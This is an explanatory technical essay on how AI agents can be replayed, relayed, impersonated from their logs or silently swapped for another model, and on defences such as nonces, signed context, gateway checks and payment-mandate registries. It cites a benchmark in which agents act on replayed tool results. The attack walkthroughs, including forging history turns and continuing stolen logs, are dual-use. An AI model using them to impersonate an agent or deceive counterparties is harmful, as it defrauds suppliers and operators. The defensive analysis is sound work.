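# Replay, Impersonation and Silent Replacement of AI Agents, and the Checks That Can Detect Them

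## How a running AI agent is put together and how it can be faked

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions, memory, tools and credentials through which it acts. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, file expense claims and buy goods. The people and programs that deal with an agent usually see only its messages. They cannot tell from a message alone which model wrote it, under which instructions, on whose machine or when. They may therefore not notice if an attacker resends an agent's old messages or builds an imitation from its records, or if a service provider puts a cheaper model behind the same address.

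Computer security has long had ways to establish who is at the other end of a connection, most of them based on secret keys. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) points out that agents often rely on weaker evidence, namely the context of the conversation and a description of each participant's role, both of which an attacker can forge. A key would not be enough either, because it identifies whoever holds it, and someone can replace several other parts of an agent while leaving the key in place. The verifier, meaning whoever wants to know whether the expected system is answering, therefore needs to know what those parts are and who can access them.

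### A purchasing agent and its parts

Suppose a manufacturer of water pumps uses an agent to buy bearings, seals and motors. The agent looks up stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes by e-mail, negotiates delivery dates and places orders of up to 20,000 euros. A human buyer has to approve anything larger. The suppliers know the agent only from its e-mails, and the manufacturer's own staff know it little better. The buyers type requests into a chat window and read the replies, and even the IT department, which set the agent up, reaches the model only by sending text to another firm's server and getting text back. The suppliers may use agents too. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a traveller's agent that books a trip by dealing with the agents of hotels and train companies, and buying bearings would work in much the same way.

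The model weights are the core of the agent. They are billions of numbers set during training, and for any given text they determine a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The serving software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete.

The harness is the software around the model. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, lists the loop, the tools, context management and the guardrails among its parts. In the pump maker's case, the harness collects an incoming e-mail, builds the input text and sends it to the model. If the output contains a request to look up the stock of a certain bearing, the harness runs the lookup and sends the result back to the model. It repeats this loop until the model has written a finished e-mail to a supplier. The harness puts the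 system prompt, a standing text with the buying rules and the 20,000-euro limit, at the start of the input.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness (which includes the instructions), tools and an environment. Kong and colleagues divide it into perception, memory, reasoning, tools and action. Neither list includes a signing key, though a key is the only part whose use a supplier can check for itself.

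| Part | In the purchasing agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An open-weight model, which anyone may download and host | The model provider that runs it; a reseller, by choosing another provider |
| System prompt | Buying rules and spending limit | The operator |
| Harness | The program that handles mail and runs the tools | The operator, or the provider where the provider hosts it |
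| Memory | Notes on suppliers, prices and past disputes | Anyone who can write to the storage |
| Tools | Stock database, e-mail, order system | The operator and the firms behind each tool |
| Signing key | Signs outgoing orders | Whoever administers the key store |

In this example, the IT department is the operator and the buyers are the users. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic sets the outer limits for Claude, the operator gives it instructions or a persona within those limits and decides how much users may change, and users may be unable to see the operator's instructions. A supplier has none of these roles and sees less than anyone who does.

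A reseller often sits between the operator and the provider. OpenRouter, for example, passes requests on to many hosting firms. By default, it picks a host for each request at random, weighted by price, speed and reliability. Follow-up requests in a conversation stay with one host for a while, and customers can restrict which hosts are used. Under the default settings, a customer's Monday and Tuesday orders may be written on different companies' machines.

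Good practice keeps the signing key away from the model. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, access tokens for outside services sit in a vault. A proxy fetches them when the model calls a tool, so neither the harness nor the code the model writes ever handles them. If the pump maker stored its signing key the same way, an attacker who tricked the model could not read the key. But the signature on an order would show only that the text had passed through the signing service, because the service would sign orders from any model connected to it.

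### The transcript carries the past

The usual interface to a language model is stateless, which means that the server carries nothing over from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the caller always sends the full history of the conversation, and OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request to its models as independent and stateless. When the bearing supplier writes its third e-mail, the harness sends the model the system prompt, the first two e-mails with the agent's replies to them, and then the third e-mail. In symbols:

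reply ~ P_θ( · | s, h, m)

θ stands for the weights, s for the system prompt and tool descriptions, h for the history and m for the new message. The tilde means the software draws the reply at random from the probabilities on the right. Last week's negotiation can affect today's reply only through s, h or m. If the harness leaves an e-mail out of h, the agent replies as though the supplier had never sent it.

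The caller supplies the history as ordinary text. Anthropic's documentation states that earlier turns need not come from Claude and that callers can insert synthetic ones. Someone with access to the harness could add a turn in which the agent accepts a price rise of 5 per cent, and the model would continue as if the agent had agreed. The documentation also shows a caller writing the opening words of the model's next answer, which the model then completes. A transcript is therefore poor evidence of who wrote each line, even when it is good evidence of what somebody sent to the model.

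Both companies also offer to store conversations. Anthropic's version, in beta testing, drops a conversation five minutes after the last request. OpenAI keeps responses for 30 days by default and also offers conversation objects, which have a durable identifier and no 30-day limit. The transcript is then stored on the provider's machines, but the model still has to process it, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input each time.

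Memory lets an agent keep information across conversations. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model outputs requests to read or write files, and the operator's application carries them out on storage that the operator controls. The model treats whatever text the application returns as the content of the file. A clerk with write access to that storage could alter the note on the bearing supplier's bank account without changing the model or the prompt.

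Providers have begun to protect one part of the history. Many models produce reasoning before they answer. Anthropic attaches a cryptographic token to this reasoning, and its servers check the token when the caller sends the reasoning back. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter rule for several 2026 models. The server compares the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages with those that first produced the reasoning, and returns an error if they differ. On most of these models, the rule covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced it to hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs. A caller can still have the reasoning removed, after which the server accepts the edited history. The check also takes place between Anthropic and its customer, so a supplier cannot see it.

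An agent's past is stored in its transcript, so restarting it from its records is routine. When a harness crashes in Anthropic's hosted service, a new one fetches the session log and resumes from the last event. An outsider with a copy of the pump maker's log, a harness and access to some language model can do nearly the same thing.

### Hashes, signatures and nonces

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can therefore check whether their model files of hundreds of gigabytes match by reading 64 characters over the telephone. This check does not show whether a server is actually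 running that file.

To sign messages digitally, the pump maker generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to every supplier. Its signing program computes a signature from the private key and the hash of the message. The supplier's program checks the signature against the message and the public key, then accepts or rejects it. Nobody can feasibly produce an acceptable signature without the private key, and the program rejects the message if anyone alters it after signing. The supplier can conclude from an accepted signature that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these characters, but not that they signed them today or that a particular model composed the text.

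To check that an answer is current, the supplier can use a nonce, an unpredictable value that its sender uses only once, such as a random 128-bit number. The supplier puts a new nonce in its request and accepts only a signed answer that contains it. The chance that an answer recorded last month contains the same 128-bit nonce is about one in 3.4 × 10^38. The signature has to cover the nonce and the text of the answer together, since otherwise an attacker could attach the new nonce to an old text. An answer that passes this check has freshness, meaning that someone produced it after this request and in reply to it.

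### Four ways to pass for the agent

Replay means reusing an agent's genuine, unaltered output in a context the agent did not produce it for. On Monday the purchasing agent orders 400 bearings in a signed e-mail. On Thursday a driver at the haulage firm, who has a copy, sends the e-mail again to divert a second delivery. The signature is valid and the text is unchanged, so the supplier ships another 400 bearings. If the supplier had required a nonce with each order, it would have rejected the e-mail on Thursday.

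In a relay, the attacker passes a live challenge to the genuine system and presents its answer as their own. For example, a fraudster writes to a supplier from a new address, claims to be the purchasing agent and asks for delivery to a different warehouse. The supplier replies with a nonce and a question about the last invoice. The fraudster forwards both to the real agent under the pretext of a routine account check, receives a correct, signed answer and sends it to the supplier. The answer is fresh, but the supplier is mistaken about who it is dealing with. The fraud succeeds because the signed answer includes the nonce and the invoice details but no delivery address.

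Log-based impersonation uses an agent's recorded messages or stored state to pass for it, by quoting them, continuing them or learning from them. For example, a contractor leaves the pump maker and takes a year of the agent's correspondence with him. He loads it as history into his own model and writes to a seal supplier that has never checked signatures. His system mentions real past orders, uses the agent's usual phrases and negotiates a new contract, including points the real agent has never discussed. The real agent may be switched off the whole time. This differs from replay, which would resend an old e-mail unaltered, because the model uses the records to write new messages.

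Substitution means serving a different model or configuration from the one promised while the interface stays the same. It doesn't require an outsider. The reseller has promised the pump maker a certain large model but sends the requests to a smaller one to save money. The e-mails still leave from the right address, with the right nonce and a valid signature, because the harness and the key have not changed. A reply from Anthropic's API includes a field naming the model, but a reseller who passes the reply on can write any name there. The pump maker is the first victim, and its suppliers then deal with an agent that may negotiate worse or misread a drawing.

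### What "the same system" can mean

Each of these deceptions leaves something about the agent unchanged, so a verifier checking whether it is still the same system has to decide which of at least four meanings of "same" to use.

Two systems can have identical weights, which comparing hashes would confirm, and still be different agents in every practical respect. Anthropic expects that Claude may negotiate for one person against another instance of Claude that acts for someone else. The pump maker's agent and the supplier's sales agent could likewise share weights while pursuing opposite goals.

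Two AI systems have the same output distribution if, for every input, they give each possible answer the same probability. Because the software draws answers at random, one system can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a single answer is weak evidence of which system produced it. Total variation distance, ½ Σ |P(y|x) − Q(y|x)|, summed over all answers y, is a common measure of the gap between distributions P and Q on an input x. If the promised model accepts a certain offer with probability 0.90, a replacement accepts it with probability 0.84, and each declines otherwise, the distance is 0.06. A verifier who initially considers both models equally likely and sees one answer can identify the right model at most 53 per cent of the time.

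The configuration is the same if everything the operator specifies matches: the model name, system prompt, tools, memory and settings. The key holder is the same if the party who signed last month's orders also signs today's. A signature check shows only that the signer has the key, so it cannot distinguish the original holder from a thief who has copied it.

An ordinary case shows how these differ. Hosting firms often save memory by rounding a model's weights to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. OpenRouter lists precisions from 32 bits down to 4 and warns that rounded models may do worse on some prompts. Suppose the reseller sends the agent's requests to a host that uses 16 bits per weight on Tuesday and to one that uses 4 on Wednesday. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number, so the weights are no longer the same. The IT department finds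 no difference in its settings, and a supplier checking signatures finds the same key. The output distribution has probably shifted a little, but nobody can measure the shift from a handful of e-mails.

Whether Wednesday's service counts as substitution depends on what the pump maker was promised. OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to hosts with a given precision. The pump maker would have a complaint if it had asked for 16 bits and received 4, but not if it had asked only for the model by name.

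## Replay of genuine outputs and the freshness checks against it

A replayed message is authentic, so neither checking its signature nor reading it closely will expose it. The haulage driver's copy of Monday's order has a valid signature, and its part number, price and phrasing are all the agent's own. But the pump maker placed one order, and the supplier is about to fill two. To notice this, the supplier has to compare the e-mail with something outside it, such as a list of orders already shipped.

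Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, put this into a formula. Let r be a genuine result and C the context in which somebody uses it, which includes the task, the state of the outside world and the point the work has reached. The binding function B(r, C) equals 1 if the result is valid in that context and 0 if it is not. Replay takes a result from its source context C_s to a target context C_t where

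B(r, C_s) = 1 and B(r, C_t) = 0.

A signature check uses only the message, the signature and the public key, so it gives the same result in the original context and in a replay. So does any inspection of the content alone. A defence against replay must use information about the context, either included in the message before signing or kept in the receiver's records.

### Agents that act on old tool results

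An agent can also be misled by replayed tool results. Its harness stores these results in caches, queues and checkpoints, and a stored result can end up in the wrong task. In one example from Zhi and colleagues, a first task looks up the status of order 1837 and a second, unrelated task has to cancel order 2941. The result of the first task ends up in the second, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead.

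This can happen without an attacker. Zhi and colleagues cite two faults from early 2026. The first, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-25536, was in a programming kit for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. If several clients shared one server object, the kit could send a correct response to the wrong client. The second was in LangGraph.js, a framework for building agents. A report from a production system described state from one conversation leaking into another and affecting later tool calls.

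To measure how agents react, Zhi and colleagues built ReplayBench, a set of 19 scenarios that range from e-mail and banking to prescriptions and smart homes. In each trial, a source task runs normally and obtains a real tool result. ReplayBench stores the result and later delivers it, unchanged, to a target task. The agent then carries on in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and a separate program inspects the sandbox afterwards to see whether the agent left it in a wrong state. The replays follow four templates:

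- Cross-task replay: a result about one object reaches a task about another.
- Stale-context replay: an approval arrives after somebody has revoked it or the resource has changed.
- Duplicate-effect replay: the result behind a completed action arrives again, and the agent repeats the action.
- Out-of-order replay: a result arrives at the wrong point in a sequence, for instance after a cancellation.

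The stored result can return by three routes, namely recovery from a database, redelivery from a queue, or resumption from a cached checkpoint.

The main experiment used cross-task replay in seven of the scenarios, with eight models and three agent frameworks (LlamaIndex, LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK). It ran ten trials for each of the 168 combinations. On average, the agent left a wrong final state in 64.9 per cent of trials, and in 64 of the combinations it did so in all ten trials.

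| Model | Mean final-state error, cross-task replay |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.967 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.843 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.219 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.019 |

The choice of model accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation, and the choice of framework accounted for less than 1 per cent. The stray result reached the agent in nearly every trial, so the models differed in whether they acted on it.

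The wording of the tasks probably raised these rates. In the e-mail case that Zhi and colleagues print in full, the agent has to verify attachment B and send it. But if the verifier is still running and the session already shows an approved object, the instructions allow the agent to act on that object. Sending attachment A was therefore a mistake that the instructions partly permitted. This makes the figures more useful for comparing models under one set of instructions than for predicting how often a deployed agent would fail. Ten trials also give only a rough estimate. GPT-5.5 failed in 80 per cent of its e-mail trials under LlamaIndex, which is compatible with a true rate from 49 to 94 per cent, and a rerun with 30 trials gave 93 per cent.

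Zhi and colleagues ran all 19 scenarios, with every template and route, only on GPT-5.5 with LlamaIndex. The mean error there was 0.989, but GPT-5.5 was among the more susceptible models, so this figure doesn't represent AI agents in general. A smaller test in the file-sharing scenario included the other models and covered the stale, duplicate and out-of-order templates. Of the 24 combinations of model and framework, 22 failed every stale-context trial, and 21 failed every trial of each of the other two templates. Qwen3.8-Max had never shared the wrong file under cross-task replay in this scenario, yet it failed every trial of these three templates. Even Claude Opus 5 must have failed every stale-context trial under at least one framework, since only two combinations passed any. Models evidently detect a mismatch between two file names more easily than a lapsed approval for the right file.

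Telling the model a result's age helped a little. In one test on GPT-5.5, Zhi and colleagues added fields for the result's age and version. The error rate fell from 1.0 to 0.6 when the result was very old, but stayed at 1.0 when it was moderately old. In another test, the state of the shared file changed without an explicit warning, and the agent went ahead every time. When the input stated that the authorisation had been revoked, the error rate dropped to 0.2, though in one of the remaining failures the agent shared the file without mentioning the revocation.

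Defences against malicious instructions poorly predict how a model handles replay. Zhi and colleagues took the same stray tool result and appended an order to act on the wrong object. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never obeyed the order, but it acted on the result in every trial when no order was added. A filter that searches tool results for hostile text will miss a replayed result, which contains none.

Zhi and colleagues then moved the decision from the model to the gateway, the ordinary program through which the agent calls its tools. They tested three checks, all with GPT-5.5 and LlamaIndex. Call-ID binding numbers each tool call and delivers a result only if its number matches the call the task is waiting for. One-shot tickets require a new, single-use permit for every action that changes something. World-state epochs attach a counter to each object, raise it whenever somebody revokes an approval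 or completes an action, and reject any action based on an older count. Each check reduced final-state errors to zero in the e-mail and file-sharing tests and blocked no legitimate actions. Because fixed code makes these decisions, the results should carry over to other models. It is less certain that a busy production system, with retries and many parallel calls, would always track the numbers correctly.

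Object-ID binding is a simpler check in which the gateway compares the object named in the result with the object of the current task. This stops an approval for one report from reaching a task about another. However, if the same approval arrives again after the agent has shared the right report, the objects still match and the check passes. In every trial, the agent then shared the report a second time. The check misses the duplicate because it covers only one part of the context C, the object, while the part that has changed is whether the action has already happened.

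### What a signed answer has to cover

The bearing supplier and the pump maker share no gateway, so the context has to travel inside the signed message. Suppose the supplier sends a request q with a new nonce N. The pump maker's signing service returns the agent's answer a, the time t and the signature

s = Sign(N ‖ H(q) ‖ H(a) ‖ t),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. The supplier verifies the signature, finds N on its list of open nonces and crosses it off, computes the two hashes itself, and checks that t lies within five minutes of its own clock. Each of the four fields blocks a different attack, which returns if the field is missing.

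| Missing field | Attack that returns |
|---|---|
| Nonce N | The attacker resends the answer to an identical request. "Confirm 400 bearings" has the same hash every time, so a second copy of a "yes" passes for five minutes. |
| Request hash H(q) | The attacker changes the question on its way to the agent and keeps the nonce. The agent agrees to 400 bearings, and the supplier takes this as a yes to 4,000. |
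| Output hash H(a) | The attacker keeps the signature and swaps the text, turning a refusal into an acceptance. |
| Time t | The attacker holds the answer back. Monday's "yes" arrives on Thursday, after the price has changed, and passes if the nonce is still open. |

The supplier could also deal with the delayed answer by making its nonces expire after five minutes. The time field is more useful to an outsider, such as an arbitrator, who did not issue the nonce and cannot tell from it when the exchange took place. However, the signer chose the value of t and could have written a false one.

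The nonce must be unpredictable as well as new, especially if the receiver does not check when the answer was signed. An attacker who can guess next week's nonce could then send it to the agent today, store the signed answer and present it next week. Mike Bond and colleagues at the University of Cambridge reported in *Chip and Skim* (2014) that some cash machines generated their supposedly unpredictable numbers with simple counters or other weak methods. A criminal with brief access to a bank card could therefore collect valid answers in advance.

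The same precautions apply to other kinds of evidence. A hardware report on what software a machine has loaded needs a nonce, since the operator could otherwise present a report made before the software changed. If an auditor reuses test questions, a provider could also store good answers and replay them.

### Nonces, timestamps and counters

Using a nonce requires an extra exchange of messages, because the receiver has to send the nonce first. ArdurAI's *ADR 021 KB JWT Server Challenged Nonce*, a design note from a small software project, shows the usual sequence. The client asks for a challenge, and the server returns a random value with a short lifetime, for example 60 seconds. The client signs the value, and the server deletes it from its list as soon as the signed message arrives, because otherwise it might accept the same message twice.

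A nonce also has to be long enough that an attacker will not meet an old one again. Suppose an attacker has recorded a million exchanges with different 64-bit nonces, all for the same request. The chance that the supplier's next nonce matches one of them is

10⁶ / 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about one in 18 trillion. The chance that any two of a million random 64-bit nonces coincide is larger, because there are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs to compare, but it still comes to only one in 37 million. With 32-bit nonces, the attacker would have a match on about one attempt in 4,300, and an even chance of at least one match after some 3,000 attempts. A 64-bit nonce is thus adequate at this scale, and a 128-bit one leaves a very large margin for a few more bytes.

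With timestamps, the purchasing agent can send an order without waiting for a challenge. The two computers' clocks must roughly agree, and the receiver has to allow some minutes for delays and clock errors. An attacker can replay a message repeatedly within those minutes unless the receiver also records which messages it has accepted. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *Agent Trust Profile*, a set of recommendations for agent credentials, advises receivers to reject a repeated token identifier for as long as the token is valid, plus the permitted clock difference. It also calls for a shared store of identifiers when several servers receive tokens. With separate stores, an attacker could use the same token once on each server.

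Counters need the least storage. The agent numbers its orders, and the supplier remembers only the highest number so far and rejects anything equal or lower. This stops duplicates permanently and needs no clock, but it does not show that an order is recent. An attacker who intercepts order 58 can keep it for a week and then deliver it if no later order has arrived. Copies of an agent that share a key must also share the counter, and restoring one copy from an old checkpoint can set the counter back.

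In practice, designers combine the methods. The receiver stores each identifier only until its expiry time, which keeps the list short, and checks the list to detect duplicates that arrive before then.

### A payment authorisation that could work twice

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 so that AI agents could pay on a person's behalf. The agent carries a mandate, a signed statement of what it may buy, which replaces the customer pressing the "pay" button. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) examined the protocol for eBay in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. Mandates had signatures and expiry times, but the specification did not require anyone to record that a mandate had been used. The same mandate could therefore authorise a second payment until it expired.

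Software agents are likely to produce such duplicates, because an agent that gets no reply tries again, and several agents working in parallel may submit the same request. Debugging logs can contain complete mandates, which anyone with access to the logs could copy. Lan and colleagues also describe a mandate for one merchant reaching another through a payment processor that serves both, because the protocol left each deployment to check that the mandate matched the merchant.

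Their remedy is a program between the agent and the merchant that makes two additional checks. For the context, the mandate's signature covers the hash

H_ctx = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope),

and the program recomputes it from the request in front of it. A mandate for a different merchant gives a different hash, and the program rejects it. For single use, the program looks up the mandate's nonce in a registry and stores it in one indivisible step. If looking up and storing were separate steps, two copies arriving at the same moment could both find the registry empty. The registry can forget a nonce once the mandate has expired. At 10,000 payments a second and a lifetime of five minutes, it would hold about three million nonces.

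In simulated attacks, a verifier with only the standard checks stopped none of the duplicates or redirected mandates, while the extended verifier stopped all of them without rejecting any legitimate payments. This result follows almost directly from the design, since Lan and colleagues built the standard verifier without the two checks needed to stop these attacks. The timing results are more informative. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions a second, which suggests that speed is no reason to omit the checks.

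AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, which Google released in April 2026, distinguishes two forms of mandate. An open mandate sets limits, such as a maximum price and a list of merchants, within which the agent may shop while the user is away. A closed mandate authorises one particular purchase and contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. Under AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the merchant must compare this hash with that of its latest checkout. This prevents a thief from using a closed mandate for a different purchase. A merchant that issues a new checkout after every sale would also catch many exact duplicates this way.

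The rules on single use are weaker. The shopping agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt. That puts the duty on the agent, which every party should regard as a potential attacker according to AP2's own security document. Payment processors, card networks and credential providers may refuse overlapping mandates but do not have to. The verification steps in AP2's *Agent Authorization* cover the signatures, the values carried over from the open mandate and the user's limits, but not a search for earlier uses. AP2's *Payment Mandate* makes the expiry time optional. It does call for a record of earlier payments where the user has allowed recurring purchases or set a total budget, since nobody could apply those limits without one.

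The sample closed mandate in the documentation contains a nonce and the name of the intended recipient. These would stop replay if the recipient had issued the nonce and marked it as used afterward. AP2 relies on a draft standard, *Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026), to check chains of mandates. The draft does not add a record of used mandates, and it refers to an older standard for the details of the final signature.

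*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) credits version 0.2 with new defences against replay but still lists replay among 48 threats to the protocol. It scores the threat at 6.3 out of 10 for a single shopping agent and 6.7 where several agents could use one authorisation at the same time, just below its 7.0 threshold for a high threat. The paper's practical attacks covered only threats above that threshold, so it did not demonstrate a replay against version 0.2. It does include single use in its security requirements for deployments. Version 0.2 has thus dealt with redirection to another checkout, but protection against a second use still depends on how each company implements the protocol.

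### Replayed sensor readings

Messages from machines can be replayed too, and a nonce is harder to use here because a pressure gauge can't include one in its reading. The best-known case is Stuxnet, the malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Ralph Langner, who analysed the code, described in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) how one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and played them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure rise. The operators saw genuine but old readings from their own plant.

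Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli had analysed this kind of attack a year before the discovery, in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). Many control systems have an alarm that predicts each reading from the previous ones and the commands sent to the machinery, and goes off if the predictions are wrong by more than the usual noise. Mo and Sinopoli proved that in a large class of systems under replay, after a short transition, this alarm goes off no more often than in normal operation, because the recorded readings fit together just as live ones do.

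Their remedy is to add a small random signal to the commands, which engineers now call a physical watermark. A simplified tank with an exact pressure gauge shows how it works. Let y_k be the deviation from the target pressure at step k, u_k the command to the valve and w_k random disturbance with variance σ²:

y_{k+1} = a·y_k + u_k + w_k.

The controller chooses u_k = −L·y_k + d_k. The first term steers the pressure back to its target, and d_k is the random signal, with mean zero and variance q. The alarm computes the prediction error

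e_{k+1} = y_{k+1} − a·y_k − u_k,

which in normal operation is simply w_k. Now an attacker replays old readings. These contain the effect of the old random signal d′_k, while the controller has just issued the new one, d_k. The prediction error becomes

e_{k+1} = w′_k + d′_k − d_k,

with variance σ² + 2q. Without the random signal, q is zero and the variance stays at σ², so the alarm has nothing to detect. With q = σ², the variance triples. If the noise is Gaussian and the alarm adds up 20 squared errors, it can catch about 90 per cent of replays with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The random signal plays the part of a nonce here. The attacker could not have known it when making the recording, and any current reading must show its effect.

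This protection sacrifices some precision. With q = σ², the variance of the pressure itself doubles, which an operator may find unacceptable. A random signal with a tenth of that variance raises the pressure's variance by only 10 per cent, but the alarm then needs about 750 readings instead of 20 to be as reliable. Mo and Sinopoli derived the equivalent trade-off for general linear systems with noisy sensors.

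The method also assumes that the attacker cannot read the new commands. An attacker who can read them and has a good model of the plant can calculate what a genuine sensor would report and send that instead. Stuxnet ran on the controllers themselves, where it could probably have read the random signal.

### Relay

Freshness checks do not stop an attacker who passes the question to the genuine system. The mathematician John Conway described the idea in *On Numbers and Games* (1976) with a girl who plays correspondence chess against two grandmasters, taking White in one game and Black in the other. She copies each grandmaster's move into the other game, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. She wins one game or draws both, and she needs to know only how to copy a move. Every move she sends is new and answers the current position, so neither opponent could expose her by choosing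 an unusual opening.

Yvo Desmedt, Claude Goutier and Samy Bengio showed in 1987 that relaying messages can defeat identity cards even when their cryptography is strong. In their scenario, a customer pays for a meal in a restaurant owned by criminals while an accomplice buys jewels across town. A radio link carries the challenges from the jeweller's terminal to the customer's card and the card's answers back. The card computes correct answers to these fresh challenges, so the customer is charged for the jewels.

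The relay against the purchasing agent worked because the signature did not cover the delivery address. If the agent signs the address, quantity and price together with the nonce, the fraudster can still forward the answer but cannot redirect the bearings. The signature should also name the intended recipient. In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published an authentication protocol in which both sides exchange nonces. In 1995, Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest participant could impersonate one person to another by relaying messages from a session with the first. He repaired the protocol by adding a name to one of the messages.

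These measures help a supplier find out what the agent has agreed to, but they are of little use for finding out who is doing the work. A consultant might sell the services of an expert agent but forward every question to someone else's agent. The client would still receive fresh, competent answers signed with the consultant's key, much as the grandmasters received good moves from the girl.

Another approach is to measure how long the answer takes. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Stefan Brands and David Chaum, 1993) describes how to do this. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a device that answers within one microsecond is at most 150 metres away. In the protocol, the device first commits to a secret string of random bits, so it cannot change them later. The verifier then sends one random bit at a time. The device combines each with its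 next secret bit and returns the result immediately, while the verifier measures the time. At the end, the device reveals its secret bits and signs all the bits exchanged. An answer relayed from far away would arrive too late, so an attacker has to guess, with a one-in-two chance of being right in each round. Over 32 rounds, the chance of guessing right every time is about one in four billion.

Distance bounding works because a simple circuit can combine two bits in almost no time. An unexplained delay of one microsecond in the device would throw the distance estimate off by 150 metres. A language model, by contrast, takes seconds to reply, and the time varies with the length of the answer, the load on the server and the tools the agent calls. Suppose the purchasing agent takes four seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second and a roughly normal distribution, and the relay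 adds 50 milliseconds. If the supplier treats the slowest 5 per cent of honest replies as suspicious, it will flag about 5.5 per cent of the relayed ones. To distinguish relayed replies from direct ones with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, the supplier would have to average about 4,300 replies, and the normal speed of the service would have to stay the same throughout. An attacker with a better connection, or one who pays for faster processing, could also make up the 50 milliseconds.

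A special chip beside the server could answer single bits fast enough, but the measurement would then apply to the chip and not to the model, which would still take seconds to write its answer. The supplier would also need to know how far away the agent should be. When a reseller such as OpenRouter chooses among hosting firms, the genuine model may be in the next city for one request and on another continent for the next. A time limit long enough for both leaves plenty of time for a relay.

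## Impersonating an agent from its logs

A relay works only while the genuine agent is running and answering, but an attacker with the agent's records, such as the contractor with his year of correspondence, can impersonate the agent even when it isn't running.

An impersonator who has an agent's logs could use them in three ways. The simplest is to search them for an old message that fits and send it. He could also give the logs to another language model as history and let it write the next message. Or he could train a model on the logs until it reproduces the agent's habits without having the logs in its input.

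| Method | What the impostor needs | A question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting the log | A copy of the log and a search program | One that requires a new answer, such as a comparison of two quotes from this morning |
| Continuing the log | The log, a harness and access to a capable model | One about an event after the theft, such as the delivery date in yesterday's e-mails |
| Training an imitation | Thousands of recorded exchanges or more, a base model and computing time | A task that the agent does well but the records hardly cover, such as reading an unusual technical drawing |

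The question about yesterday's e-mails is the most useful, because it catches any impostor whose records end earlier, however good the model. The supplier took part in the exchange, so it can check the answer against its own files. The question about the drawing is less reliable, since the contractor may have access to a model that reads drawings better than the real agent does. None of these questions helps if the contractor still receives copies of new e-mails or can relay the questions to the real agent.

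### A table with every answer

Quoting would work perfectly if the log contained an answer to everything. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a log in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one side's replies make sense. A simple machine looks for conversations that begin with the words typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. If the programmers wrote the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine could hold an hour's conversation as her by searching the list. Block concluded that sensible answers alone do not show intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces them.

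Block compared the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies. The person at the other end of the radio hears the question, but the people who wrote the list finished before anyone asked it. Relaying a question to an agent differs from quoting its logs in the same way.

For a language model, the size of the table is easy to calculate. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token prompts is

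50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10^94. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store some 10^14 answers. A log of a billion exchanges would cover at most one part in 10^85 of the table. Longer messages make this far worse. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed messages of up to 500 characters made up mostly of common words, and estimated 3.3 × 10^367 possibilities for a single message.

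Block answered the objection about size by saying that his machine only had to be logically possible. That is enough for an argument about the concept of intelligence, but a supplier deals with impostors who have ordinary computers. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) takes into account that the table, though finite, requires resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

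The calculation shows that no real log can contain a reply to every possible question, but a log may still contain replies to the questions people actually ask. Most of the 10^94 prompts are gibberish, and suppliers mostly write about prices, quantities and delivery dates. If the log contains a usable reply to 90 per cent of routine questions, the contractor has a 59 per cent chance of being able to answer five of them from it. The huge number of possible questions helps the supplier only if they ask one the contractor could not have expected.

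The calculation also does not limit an impostor who uses a language model. A model that takes up a few hundred gigabytes can answer any of the 10^94 prompts, because it computes its answers and does not have to store them.

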